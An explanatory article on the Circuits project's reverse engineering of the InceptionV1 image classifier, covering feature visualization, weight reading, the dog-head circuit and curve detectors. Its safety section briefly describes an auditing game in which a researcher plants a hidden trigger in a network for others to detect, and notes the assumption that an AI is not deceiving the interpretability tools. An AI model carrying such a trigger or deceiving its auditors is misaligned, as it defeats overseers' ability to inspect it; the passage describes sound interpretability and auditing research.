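# The Circuits Project on InceptionV1 and CLIP: Reverse Engineering an Image Classifier, and Why It Was Never Finished

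## Image classifiers, InceptionV1 and how a neuron is studied

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and ranks the labels that might fit it. Researchers at Google built it in 2014. From 2018 to 2021 a small team, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, tried to reverse engineer it by working out what each of its internal units detects and how the numbers connecting those units make it do so. The team called the project Circuits, and in 2021 it applied some of the same methods to the image side of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. A few groups of units now have very detailed explanations, but nobody has published an account of the whole network.

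InceptionV1 is small and does one task, so the project tests whether people can completely understand, and therefore audit, at least a narrow system.

Like other neural networks, InceptionV1 gets its behaviour from millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training repeatedly runs labelled images through the network and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This produces a working classifier but no explanation of how it works.

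### How a convolutional network computes

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It receives a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel that give the amounts of red, green and blue. The grid of numbers for each color is called a channel.

The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At every stop it multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces a negative total with zero. That last step goes by the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In symbols:

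output = max(0, bias + Σ weight × input)

Take a strip of a grey image three pixels high and six wide, where 0 is black and 9 is bright, and let every row read 0 0 9 9 9 0. Let the filter be three by three, with every row reading −1 0 +1, and set the bias to zero. The filter fits in four positions:

| Columns under the filter | Values in each row | Weighted sum over three rows | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
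| 1 to 3 | 0 0 9 | 3 × (0 + 9) = 27 | 27 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 9 9 | 3 × (0 + 9) = 27 | 27 |
| 3 to 5 | 9 9 9 | 3 × (−9 + 9) = 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 9 9 0 | 3 × (−9 + 0) = −27 | 0 |

This filter detects a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. It outputs zero on an even surface, and also on the opposite edge, because ReLU turns the −27 into zero. To detect both kinds of edge, a network needs a second filter with the signs reversed.

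Each filter produces one grid of outputs, which is a channel for the next layer. Each filter in that next layer spans all the channels below it, so it can combine, for example, a vertical edge with a horizontal edge just beneath it. Activity in a lower channel excites the higher one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

The circuits team uses "neuron" for a whole channel, meaning one detector applied at every position. Others call this a "unit" or "feature map", and some reserve "neuron" for a channel at a single position. The patch of the original image that can affect a neuron's output at one position is its receptive field. It grows with depth because each position in a layer takes input from a neighbourhood of positions in the layer below. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, which shrinks the grid and makes the receptive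 field grow faster.

### InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the network in *Going deeper with convolutions* as their entry to that year's ImageNet challenge, an image recognition competition. They called the entry GoogLeNet, in homage to the early convolutional network LeNet, and codenamed the general design Inception. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses.

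GoogLeNet won with an error of 6.67%. Its developers got this figure by averaging the predictions of seven networks, each applied to 144 crops of every image. A single network with one crop per image had an error of 10.07%, which is the fairer figure for the network that the circuits team studied.

The parameter counts in Szegedy and colleagues' table add up to about 6.8 million. The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) gives 60 million for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and 138 million for VGG-19, a network from the same year as GoogLeNet. The designers deliberately kept the network small, mostly working to a limit of 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, so that it would need little enough computation for real use.

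Part of the saving comes from the module that the network repeats nine times. Each module sends its input down four parallel branches: one with 1×1 filters, one with 3×3 filters, one with 5×5 filters, and one that pools first. It then stacks the four sets of output channels. Large filters over many channels need many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches start with a bottleneck, a layer of 1×1 filters that reduces the number of channels. In the first module, 192 channels come in and the 5×5 branch puts out 32. Connecting them directly would take 192 × 32 × 25 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the input to 16 channels first takes 3,072 + 12,800 = 15,872 weights.

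Bottlenecks make the weights harder to read, since one neuron can affect another without a direct connection. The circuits team worked around this by multiplying the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it and treating the product as one connection (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, *Zoom In*, 2020). The product is an approximation because it ignores the ReLU between the two sets of weights.

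The layer names in the table below are the circuits team's. The receptive fields follow from the filter sizes and the pooling steps.

| Layer | Largest filter | Neurons | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 5×5 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 | 480 | 91 |

The team calls these five layers, which have 1,056 neurons in total, early vision. Seven more modules follow: mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. From mixed4b onward, a receptive field can span the whole image. The network averages the last module's output over all positions and turns the result into 1,000 scores. A label such as 4b:409 means neuron 409 in mixed4b.

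Chris Olah, who began the circuits work, says in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. The layers named here have only about 5,800 outputs, so his figure presumably also counts bottleneck and classifier units.

InceptionV1 is a narrow system that maps one image to 1,000 scores, one for each label, in a single pass. It keeps no memory from one image to the next, writes no text and takes no actions. Given a photograph of something outside its list, it still ranks the same 1,000 labels. The network is nevertheless complex. Its categories include about a hundred kinds of dog, with the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog as separate classes, so training has produced many neurons for parts of dogs.

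### Dataset examples and feature visualization

The obvious way to find out what a neuron detects is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it. These photographs, called dataset examples, are real images, so they show what activates the neuron in practice. Researchers can sample weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest.

The images that excite a neuron may not show which feature it detects, because features often appear together in photographs. The images that excite neuron 4b:409 show dogs' heads. That fits a dog-head detector, but as Olah points out, it also fits a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. Looking at more dog photographs wouldn't easily distinguish between the three.

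Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates the neuron, rather than searching a dataset for one. It starts from random noise and computes how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This uses the same calculus as training a network, but the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The method then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. This is called gradient ascent on the input. Any structure that emerges does so because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence that dataset examples lack. For 4b:409, the image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which favours the dog-head interpretation.

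*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) frames the idea as an optimization problem of finding the input x, among all inputs with a fixed norm ρ, that maximizes the unit's activation h(x).

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images, starting from nine random images for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

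On larger networks the plain method fails, producing fine, high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the neuron but resemble no recognizable object. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) got recognizable bananas out of noise by requiring the image to share some statistics with photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, a sign that the network had not separated the object from the person lifting it. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, which turned clouds into birds. This variant became famous as DeepDream.

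In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined such techniques into a working method and published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet. The method shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. It also adjusts the image's spatial frequencies, rescaled to have equal energy, instead of its individual pixels. Each image took 2,560 steps.

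Every such constraint is a compromise. Without any constraint, the result is noise that no camera would record. With a very strong one, such as a second network that generates only realistic photographs, it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the constraint. Dataset examples are at the far end of this scale, with all their misleading correlations.

Feature visualization also tends to show one extreme case. For neuron 143 of mixed4a, simple optimization gives something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures at once and added a term rewarding differences between them, some had no eyes, only fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with dog-like colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can also put unrelated objects into the pictures.

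So the two methods provide a partial check on each other. Neither shows how the neuron computes its response or what later layers do with it. Later experiments examined how much these pictures help a person predict a neuron's behaviour.

### The dispute over meaningful neurons

By 2018 there was a good deal of evidence that single neurons represent recognizable things. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found units that detect objects in a network trained only to classify scenes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for such units. They assembled images marked, mostly pixel by pixel, with some 1,200 concepts ranging from colours to whole objects. They labelled a unit with a concept if the regions where it fired most strongly overlapped enough with the regions marked for that concept. They tested several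 networks, including GoogLeNet.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in the same space. They treated the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet as the axes of a space and rotated the axes at random. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network classifies exactly as before, yet the rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This was evidence against a finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared images that excite single units with images that excite random combinations of units and found both sets equally meaningful. That comparison relied on judging rows of images by eye, whereas Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that each set of axes matched. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported a result in between, that random directions often look interpretable,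 but less often than neurons do.

Some sceptics argued that networks recognize objects by texture and make little use of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and GoogLeNet chose it 31.2% of the time. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced a network that classifies images from patches 33 pixels wide and ignores how the patches are arranged. Its top five labels still included the right one 87.6% of the time.

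Later papers have found problems with the cat-and-elephant test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the "texture" half of these images also carries colour and bits of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further cases of shape leaking into the texture cue. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50, a standard network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away. It kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people, when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the tiles. Shuffling also creates seams that photographs don't have, so missing shape may not explain the whole loss.

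A more basic problem with the texture argument, for anyone studying neurons, is that it concerns the network's final answers. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that middle layers may encode shape even when texture decides the output. A network can have a curve detector in mixed3b and still misclassify a cat with elephant skin.

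Other sceptics granted that selective neurons exist and doubted that they matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, silenced channels one at a time and measured the damage. They compared it with each channel's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's mean activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity across all other classes. A score of 1 means the channel is active for only one class. Highly selective channels were no more important than unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, more selective channels tended to be less important (the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43).

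Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got the same overall result and then broke it down by class. They removed a unit selective for beds from a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms, but overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4% because it is an average over all 365 classes.

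Removing one neuron can understate its importance, because a second neuron carrying the same information can mask the loss. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on this method could explain why such studies conflict, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) still concludes that class selectivity may be a red herring. That may well be right about classes, but Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features. A curve detector would presumably score low on their index, since curves appear in every category. Their result therefore has little bearing on most of early vision.

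Some of the disagreement was about terminology. Olah and colleagues observe that people had no clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". That difference ought to show in the weights connecting a neuron to the layer below. None of these experiments traced those weights, but Olah had started trying to interpret them in 2018.

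## The plan to read every neuron, 2018 to 2020

Olah began by trying to explain the behaviour of single neurons from their weights, and built software tools to help. Gabriel Goh, a colleague on OpenAI's Clarity team, extended the work and described the first recurring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain. *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits series in the online journal Distill in March 2020, gives this history at its end.

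The Clarity team wanted to go through the network neuron by neuron, even if that took thousands of hours, whereas most interpretability research looks for a simple explanation of what a whole network does. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, compared the goal to decompiling a program. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions. Training a network produces only something like the instructions, and the team wanted to recover something like the source code. According to Hubinger, Olah thought the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but would be readable and faithful to the network. Olah replied that the post described his views fairly accurately.

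The main motive was safety. If developers could read a system, they could inspect it before release and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that the team used to measure its progress. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger adds the condition that the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools, which is unlikely to be a problem with InceptionV1.

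Olah had also found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. He theorized that weak networks lack the capacity to represent a full concept and rely on muddled substitutes. He expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, up to roughly human performance, and then to develop concepts that people would find alien.

In his 2020 talk, Olah reduced the plan to two steps, which he called "not at all easy": correctly understand all the neurons, then understand the weights connecting them. The order matters because a weight means little unless you know what it connects. Researchers had often looked at the weights of a network's first layer, where the inputs are red, green and blue, but in deeper layers the inputs are other neurons, which have to be understood first.

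### Three claims

Olah and colleagues based the plan on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron. People can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

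Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might turn out to be false. They also meant their claims partly as advice on how to study networks, so a counterexample wouldn't necessarily be enough to reject them.

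"Zoom In" supported its claim about features with a few worked examples, including curve detectors, and with the researchers' own experience. Thousands of hours of study had led them to believe that the typical neuron is understandable. They admitted that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a major problem.

Another difficulty was that nobody had an exact definition of a feature. In the essay's glossary, a meaningful feature responds to an "articulable property of the input", which leaves people to judge what counts as articulable. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said he still had no compelling definition. He wanted one that didn't depend on people, something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he didn't know how to make that precise.

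The team called its evidence for universality anecdotal. It had seen a couple of low-level features in several networks. If the claim were false, circuits research could continue, but researchers could learn little about other networks from a catalogue of InceptionV1's features. They would have to choose a few networks that matter to society and study each one from scratch.

The claim about circuits is the easiest to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, but such a prediction covers only a tiny part of the network. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about the whole network's behaviour into statements about circuits. A complete audit depends on that step, which was a conjecture in 2020.

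### How a weight becomes readable

The weights between two layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a small grid, for example five by five, with one weight for each offset.

A reader can learn almost nothing from the grid alone. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to invent names for the variables. The team used feature visualizations as the names, putting one at each end of a connection. Neuron 4c:447, for example, responds to cars, and its inputs include detectors for windows and for wheels. The window detector excites it at the top of the grid and the wheel detector at the bottom. A reader who knows what the neurons detect can therefore read the weights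 as a rough description of a car, with windows above wheels.

This method could go wrong if the names are wrong. Olah answered in the 2023 talk that the pictures are only names and the weights are the real definition. Someone who doubts the window detector can examine its weights from the layer below, then those of its inputs, and so on down to the pixels. He conceded that this is a lot of work. A mistake about an early neuron can also affect the explanation of every later neuron that depends on it.

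Many connections pass through a bottleneck, whose few channels carry so much compressed information that they are often polysemantic. Naming them doesn't help much. Voss and colleagues use the term expanded weights for the multiplied-out weights that skip over them. For an earlier neuron a, a later neuron c and an offset p, the expanded weight is a sum over the bottleneck channels b:

expanded weight (a to c, at p) = Σ weight (a to b) × weight (b to c, at p)

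The 5×5 branch of mixed3a has 16 bottleneck channels, so each expanded weight is the sum of 16 products. In practice, the team got the same weights by computing gradients through the network, after removing each non-linear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one.

The same calculation can span several layers. Neuron 3b:208 responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a all distinguish black and white from colour, but this doesn't make the overall arrangement obvious. Expanding the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, shows that together these inputs respond to a lack of colour in the centre.

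Expanded weights can also hide a connection completely. Neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between objects, partly by responding when one side of a patch has fine texture and the other side is smooth. It responds whichever side the texture is on. A simplified version, where L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, looks like this:

boundary = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

If L is 5 and R is 1, the output is 4. The expanded weights leave out the two ReLUs, which reduces the sum to (L − R) + (R − L), and this is always zero. The expanded weights therefore show no effect of fine texture on the neuron, even though fine texture can strongly excite or inhibit it. Voss and colleagues suggest checking such cases by computing gradients on particular images, or by finding the strongest excitation one neuron can produce in another.

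The number of connections is another problem. The team generally read only the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues said they didn't know how much of the explanation was in the many small ones. The team sometimes compressed many weights into a few components, which worked well for families of similar neurons. But the components can mix unrelated things, and using different components for every neuron makes it hard to combine the explanations into one account of the network.

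Readers immediately noticed the danger for audits. In a discussion of *Zoom In* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter worried that researchers would become good at telling stories about 95% of the weights while missing something important in the other 5%. A reply suggested rebuilding the network from only the parts people understood and measuring how much performance it lost. This is a good test because it quantifies what the explanation leaves out, but a small loss wouldn't rule out a rare but serious behaviour in the discarded weights.

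### The dog-head circuit

The most ambitious circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, and detects dogs' heads. A dog in a photograph may face left or right, and the label should be the same either way. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 handles the two directions separately and then combines them, although it would be easier to respond to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur.

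The circuit works as follows:

1. One set of neurons responds to parts of dogs facing left, and a mirrored set responds to parts of dogs facing right. The two pathways run side by side over three layers.
2. At each step, the pathways tend to inhibit each other through negative weights. Evidence for a left-facing head therefore counts against a right-facing one.
3. Some neurons in mixed4b respond to a head together with a neck. Their weights from the head detectors in mixed4a are positive only on the side where the head should be.
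4. Later neurons take positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing in either direction. The team calls this "unioning over cases".

Inhibition makes the circuit more selective than a simple sum would be. Suppose an image patch scores 4 as a left-facing head and 1 as a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's score and applies ReLU, the left pathway outputs 3 and the right outputs 0, so the union receives 3. A scrambled patch that scores 4 in both directions produces 0 in both pathways. The real weights don't cancel this neatly, but Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some properties of an XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

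The union also depends on the head's position. Left-facing heads excite the final neuron in a region that extends from the centre in one direction, and right-facing heads in a region that extends in another, so the snouts converge on the same point.

The dog-head circuit is evidence against the view that image classifiers only recognize collections of local textures, because its weights, unlike those of Brendel and Bethge's patch-based network, depend on how the parts are arranged. But this is only one circuit, and Olah and colleagues note that eyes, fur and other parts also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections.

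In June 2020, Olah reported an editing test in which the team removed the detector for a right-facing head with a neck, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. This test is more specific than the experiments by Morcos and Zhou, which measured how silencing neurons affected accuracy. "Facing right" isn't one of the network's 1,000 labels, so nobody would expect these errors from the neuron's class selectivity, but they follow directly from the explanation of the weights.

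Olah reported the direction of the effect but not its size. A stronger test would compare the errors on right-facing animals with those on left-facing ones, and with the errors after removing an unrelated neuron. *Zoom In* promised a full article on the circuit, with experiments on edited weights, but none of the nine articles in the Circuits series covers it.

### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

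The second article in the series classified every neuron in early vision. It grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about each neuron in InceptionV1. The team looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples and connections to neighbouring layers, then grouped similar neurons. Many of the groups contain neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations or colours.

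| Layer | Some of the main groups | Example of how a neuron gets its response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters (small striped edge detectors), colour contrasts | Weights applied directly to pixels |
| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that ignore which side is dark | Positive weights from an edge filter and from its light-dark reversal |
| conv2d2 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures | Edge detectors at neighbouring positions |
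| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, black-and-white detectors | Negative weights from colour detectors, so that colour silences the neuron |
| mixed3b | Object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, very small heads | Simpler fur detectors arranged so that the hairs converge |

Deeper layers have more groups of neurons, and the groups are harder to describe. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of the article, 85% of the neurons in conv2d0 fall into two categories, while mixed3b has over a dozen categories. Edge detectors in the first layer had been familiar for years, but some of the groups in the layers between these two were new to the team.

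The filters in conv2d0 are messier than those in other vision networks, possibly because training signals reached the early layers weakly. Later training techniques have reduced this problem.

The classification of conv2d1 shows why connections are useful evidence. Edge filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. A neuron in conv2d1 can take positive input from both filters in a pair, so that it detects the edge whichever side is dark. This is a much simpler case of the union in the dog-head circuit, and each connection has only one weight because conv2d1 uses 1×1 filters.

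The team also compared its groups with automatic labels from Network Dissection, which matches neurons to marked regions in photographs. Network Dissection labelled neuron 3b:372 as a cat detector, but the team thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left. Because the method uses a fixed list of concepts, it misses features that aren't on the list. People who label neurons by hand don't have this limitation, but they may see categories that don't matter to the network.

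The team acknowledged that its whole taxonomy might be somewhat arbitrary. It described the neuron families as ad hoc, suspecting that some were real but calling many others categories of convenience or categories in which it had low confidence. The team wrote entire articles about a few neurons but studied many others for only a few minutes.

Some neurons in mixed3b did not fit any simple description. They seemed to be an intermediate step toward detecting parts of animals, but they still responded to many other things. They were too complex to call edge or texture detectors and not specific enough to call eye or head detectors.

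Readers could check some of this themselves. Clicking on a neuron in the article showed its 50 strongest connections to the layers before and after, including those the text didn't discuss. The team also published the groups as data files. That made cherry-picked examples easier to spot, although it didn't independently measure whether the groups were right.

### The 2020 count and the challenge

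Olah gave the project's clearest progress figures on June 15, 2020, in his talk at a tutorial on interpretable machine learning at the computer vision conference CVPR. He said the team understood about 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision.

The two figures imply much lower coverage in later layers, assuming that they count neurons in the same way and that "coverage" means the same standard as "quite well":

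| Part of the network | Neurons | Understood | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early vision | 1,056 | about 850 | 80% |
| Everything else | about 8,950 | about 2,150 | 24% |
| Whole network | about 10,000 | about 3,000 | 30% |

The assumption may well be wrong, because the total of 10,000 presumably includes more than layer outputs, while the 1,056 counts only layer outputs. If all the neurons the team understood were among the roughly 5,800 layer outputs, the share understood in the later layers would be about 45%. Either way, the team had explained most of early vision and less than half of the rest.

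The count also doesn't show how many of the other 7,000 neurons the team had studied without success and how many it hadn't yet studied. It therefore can't establish whether the typical neuron is understandable, as *Zoom In* proposed. It measures progress only on the first step of the plan, and Olah gave no corresponding figure for weights.

In the same talk he challenged researchers to "fully understand" a single neural network. He said that no one understood any non-trivial one. He thought that showing it was possible, even with immense effort, would profoundly change the discussion about neural networks. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate because the team had already put so much work into it.

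Olah left the definition of success open as part of the challenge, asking how to formalize full understanding and what the team would still need to do to reach it. He also listed unsolved problems that stood in the way, including how to detect polysemantic neurons without inspecting each by hand, and whether some features were invisible because they were always small parts of many neurons.

The challenge was still open in 2024, when *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* described its work as a return to "the original project of understanding InceptionV1". Reading a language model like a computer program is also still an ambitious hope, according to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

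In June 2020 the project's online channel had more than 300 members, but only about 20 were active and about ten were researchers working on circuits. Each of those ten would have had to study about 700 of the remaining neurons, in addition to the weights.

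## Curve detectors: ten neurons studied in full

Ten neurons in mixed3b had received far more attention than most of the neurons that Olah counted as understood in 2020. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that these ten all respond to curves, each in a different orientation. Cammarata then turned Olah's early experiments into a detailed study of the whole family. The ten are probably the best characterized neurons in InceptionV1, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

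A curve detector responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and most strongly to arcs that bulge in one direction. Olah and colleagues exclude from the family any neuron that uses curves to detect something larger, such as a circle, a spiral or an S-shape. They also exclude detectors for straight lines and sharp corners.

The team chose curves because they fall between features everyone accepts, such as edges, and features sceptics dispute, such as ears and faces. Artificial curves are easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the input. Even so, programmers have never found a fully satisfactory way to detect curves across ordinary photographs, and InceptionV1 was not explicitly trained to detect them.

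"This neuron detects curves" combines several claims, which the team separated:

- Causality: the curve itself excites the neuron, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

### Seven lines of evidence

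*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. Each makes a different alternative explanation less likely.

| Evidence | Finding | Alternative it counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature visualization | Optimized images contain curves, even with a term that rewards variety | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves |
| Dataset examples | Strong responses come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from flawed or tilted curves | The optimized images show a pattern that plays no part in real photographs |
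| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite the neuron, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly | The neuron depends on a particular object or texture, or detects lines in general |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector's response fades and the next one's grows | The ten neurons detect unrelated things |
| Implementation | The large weights form a recognizable method for detecting curves | A second kind of image commonly excites the neuron through other strong connections |
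| Use | Later detectors for circles, spirals and 3D shapes take input from curve detectors in sensible positions | The response to curves is an accident with no effect on later layers |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar responses | The explanation is plausible but would not work |

The first four arguments only require comparing images with responses. Neuroscientists have long used three of them (dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning) on animals. The last three depend on the weights, which neuroscientists can rarely measure in a brain.

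Olah and colleagues accept that all seven tests together can't rule out a rare second kind of image that also excites the neurons. They conclude that curves cause the responses, that each neuron has its own orientation, and that any other cause must be rare or weak. They think this meets the standard of evidence in neuroscience. An audit may need a higher standard, because these tests are most likely to miss rare exceptions. In the team's auditing game, for example, the altered network might misbehave only when a dog and a cat appear together.

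### What excites neuron 3b:379

Some experiments took a lot of manual work, so the team ran them on only one neuron, 3b:379, and expected the same ideas to apply to the other nine.

The team began by measuring how often the neuron fires. Before ReLU, its value averages about −200 across the dataset and is positive in just 11% of cases. Above zero, larger values become exponentially rarer, so strong responses are a tiny fraction of the total.

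The team then sampled images at random from every level of response, including the negative values that ReLU normally hides:

| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly tilted or otherwise flawed |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
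| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation |

This gradual change is better evidence than the top images alone, because a neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to something different. But many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so this table alone doesn't rule out that the neuron is a clock detector.

To find out which part of an image caused a response, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in mixed3a by its weight to 3b:379:

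contribution = activation of the earlier neuron × weight to 3b:379

The team then used feature visualization to turn all the contributions into a picture. For the clocks, the pictures showed the curved rim. The calculation is approximate because it relies on expanded weights.

Cammarata also compared the neuron's responses with his own judgement. He took a fixed number of images from each band of activation, over 800 in total, and labelled them without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve, meaning a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the highest activations and opposing curves at the lowest.

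Some images that he had labelled as unrelated still activated the neuron. When the team looked at the contributions for these images, many turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The team suggested that 3b:379 might be better than a person at finding curves. That is possible, but the contributions are weak evidence for it, because they show only that early curve detectors in mixed3a fired, and those neurons may not have been responding to real curves either.

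Because strong responses are so rare, most of the neuron's activity consists of weak responses, where Cammarata's labels were least reliable. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by its size:

contribution to expected value = activation × probability of that activation

Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on 100 image patches and 500 on four others. The weak responses add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 2,000, so the strong responses supply two thirds of the neuron's total output even though they make up only 4% of the cases in which it fires. An activation level's share of total output is a reasonable measure of how much that level matters to later layers, although pooling gives strong responses even more influence.

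By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. The team considered the measure conservative and attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves support the labelling-error explanation, but the 55% is the weakest number in the study because it depends on the judgement of one person who already believed that the neuron detected curves, and because "imperfect curve" is a broad category. This figure alone establishes that the neuron often responds to curves, but it doesn't rule out other functions.

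### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

The joint tuning experiment tested whether the ten neurons are rotated versions of one another. The team took photographs that excited one detector, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten neurons. Each neuron's response, plotted against orientation, formed a bell-shaped curve around the neuron's own orientation. Neuroscientists call this kind of plot a tuning curve. As one neuron stopped firing, another started. Olah and colleagues say Brian Wandell made the work much stronger by pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons.

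Rotating a photograph of a curve does not change the curve's radius, colour or texture, so the team wrote a program that drew curves and could vary each property separately. Simple drawings excited the neurons strongly, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. That average comes mostly from patches without a clear curve, so the figure measures how unusual the response is. It does not measure how well the neurons distinguish curves from similar shapes.

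The team plotted the response to every combination of radius and orientation. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and they responded to tighter curves over a wider range of orientations. A straight line contains no curve orientation and a full circle contains every one, so a tighter arc is more likely to include the orientation that a given neuron detects.

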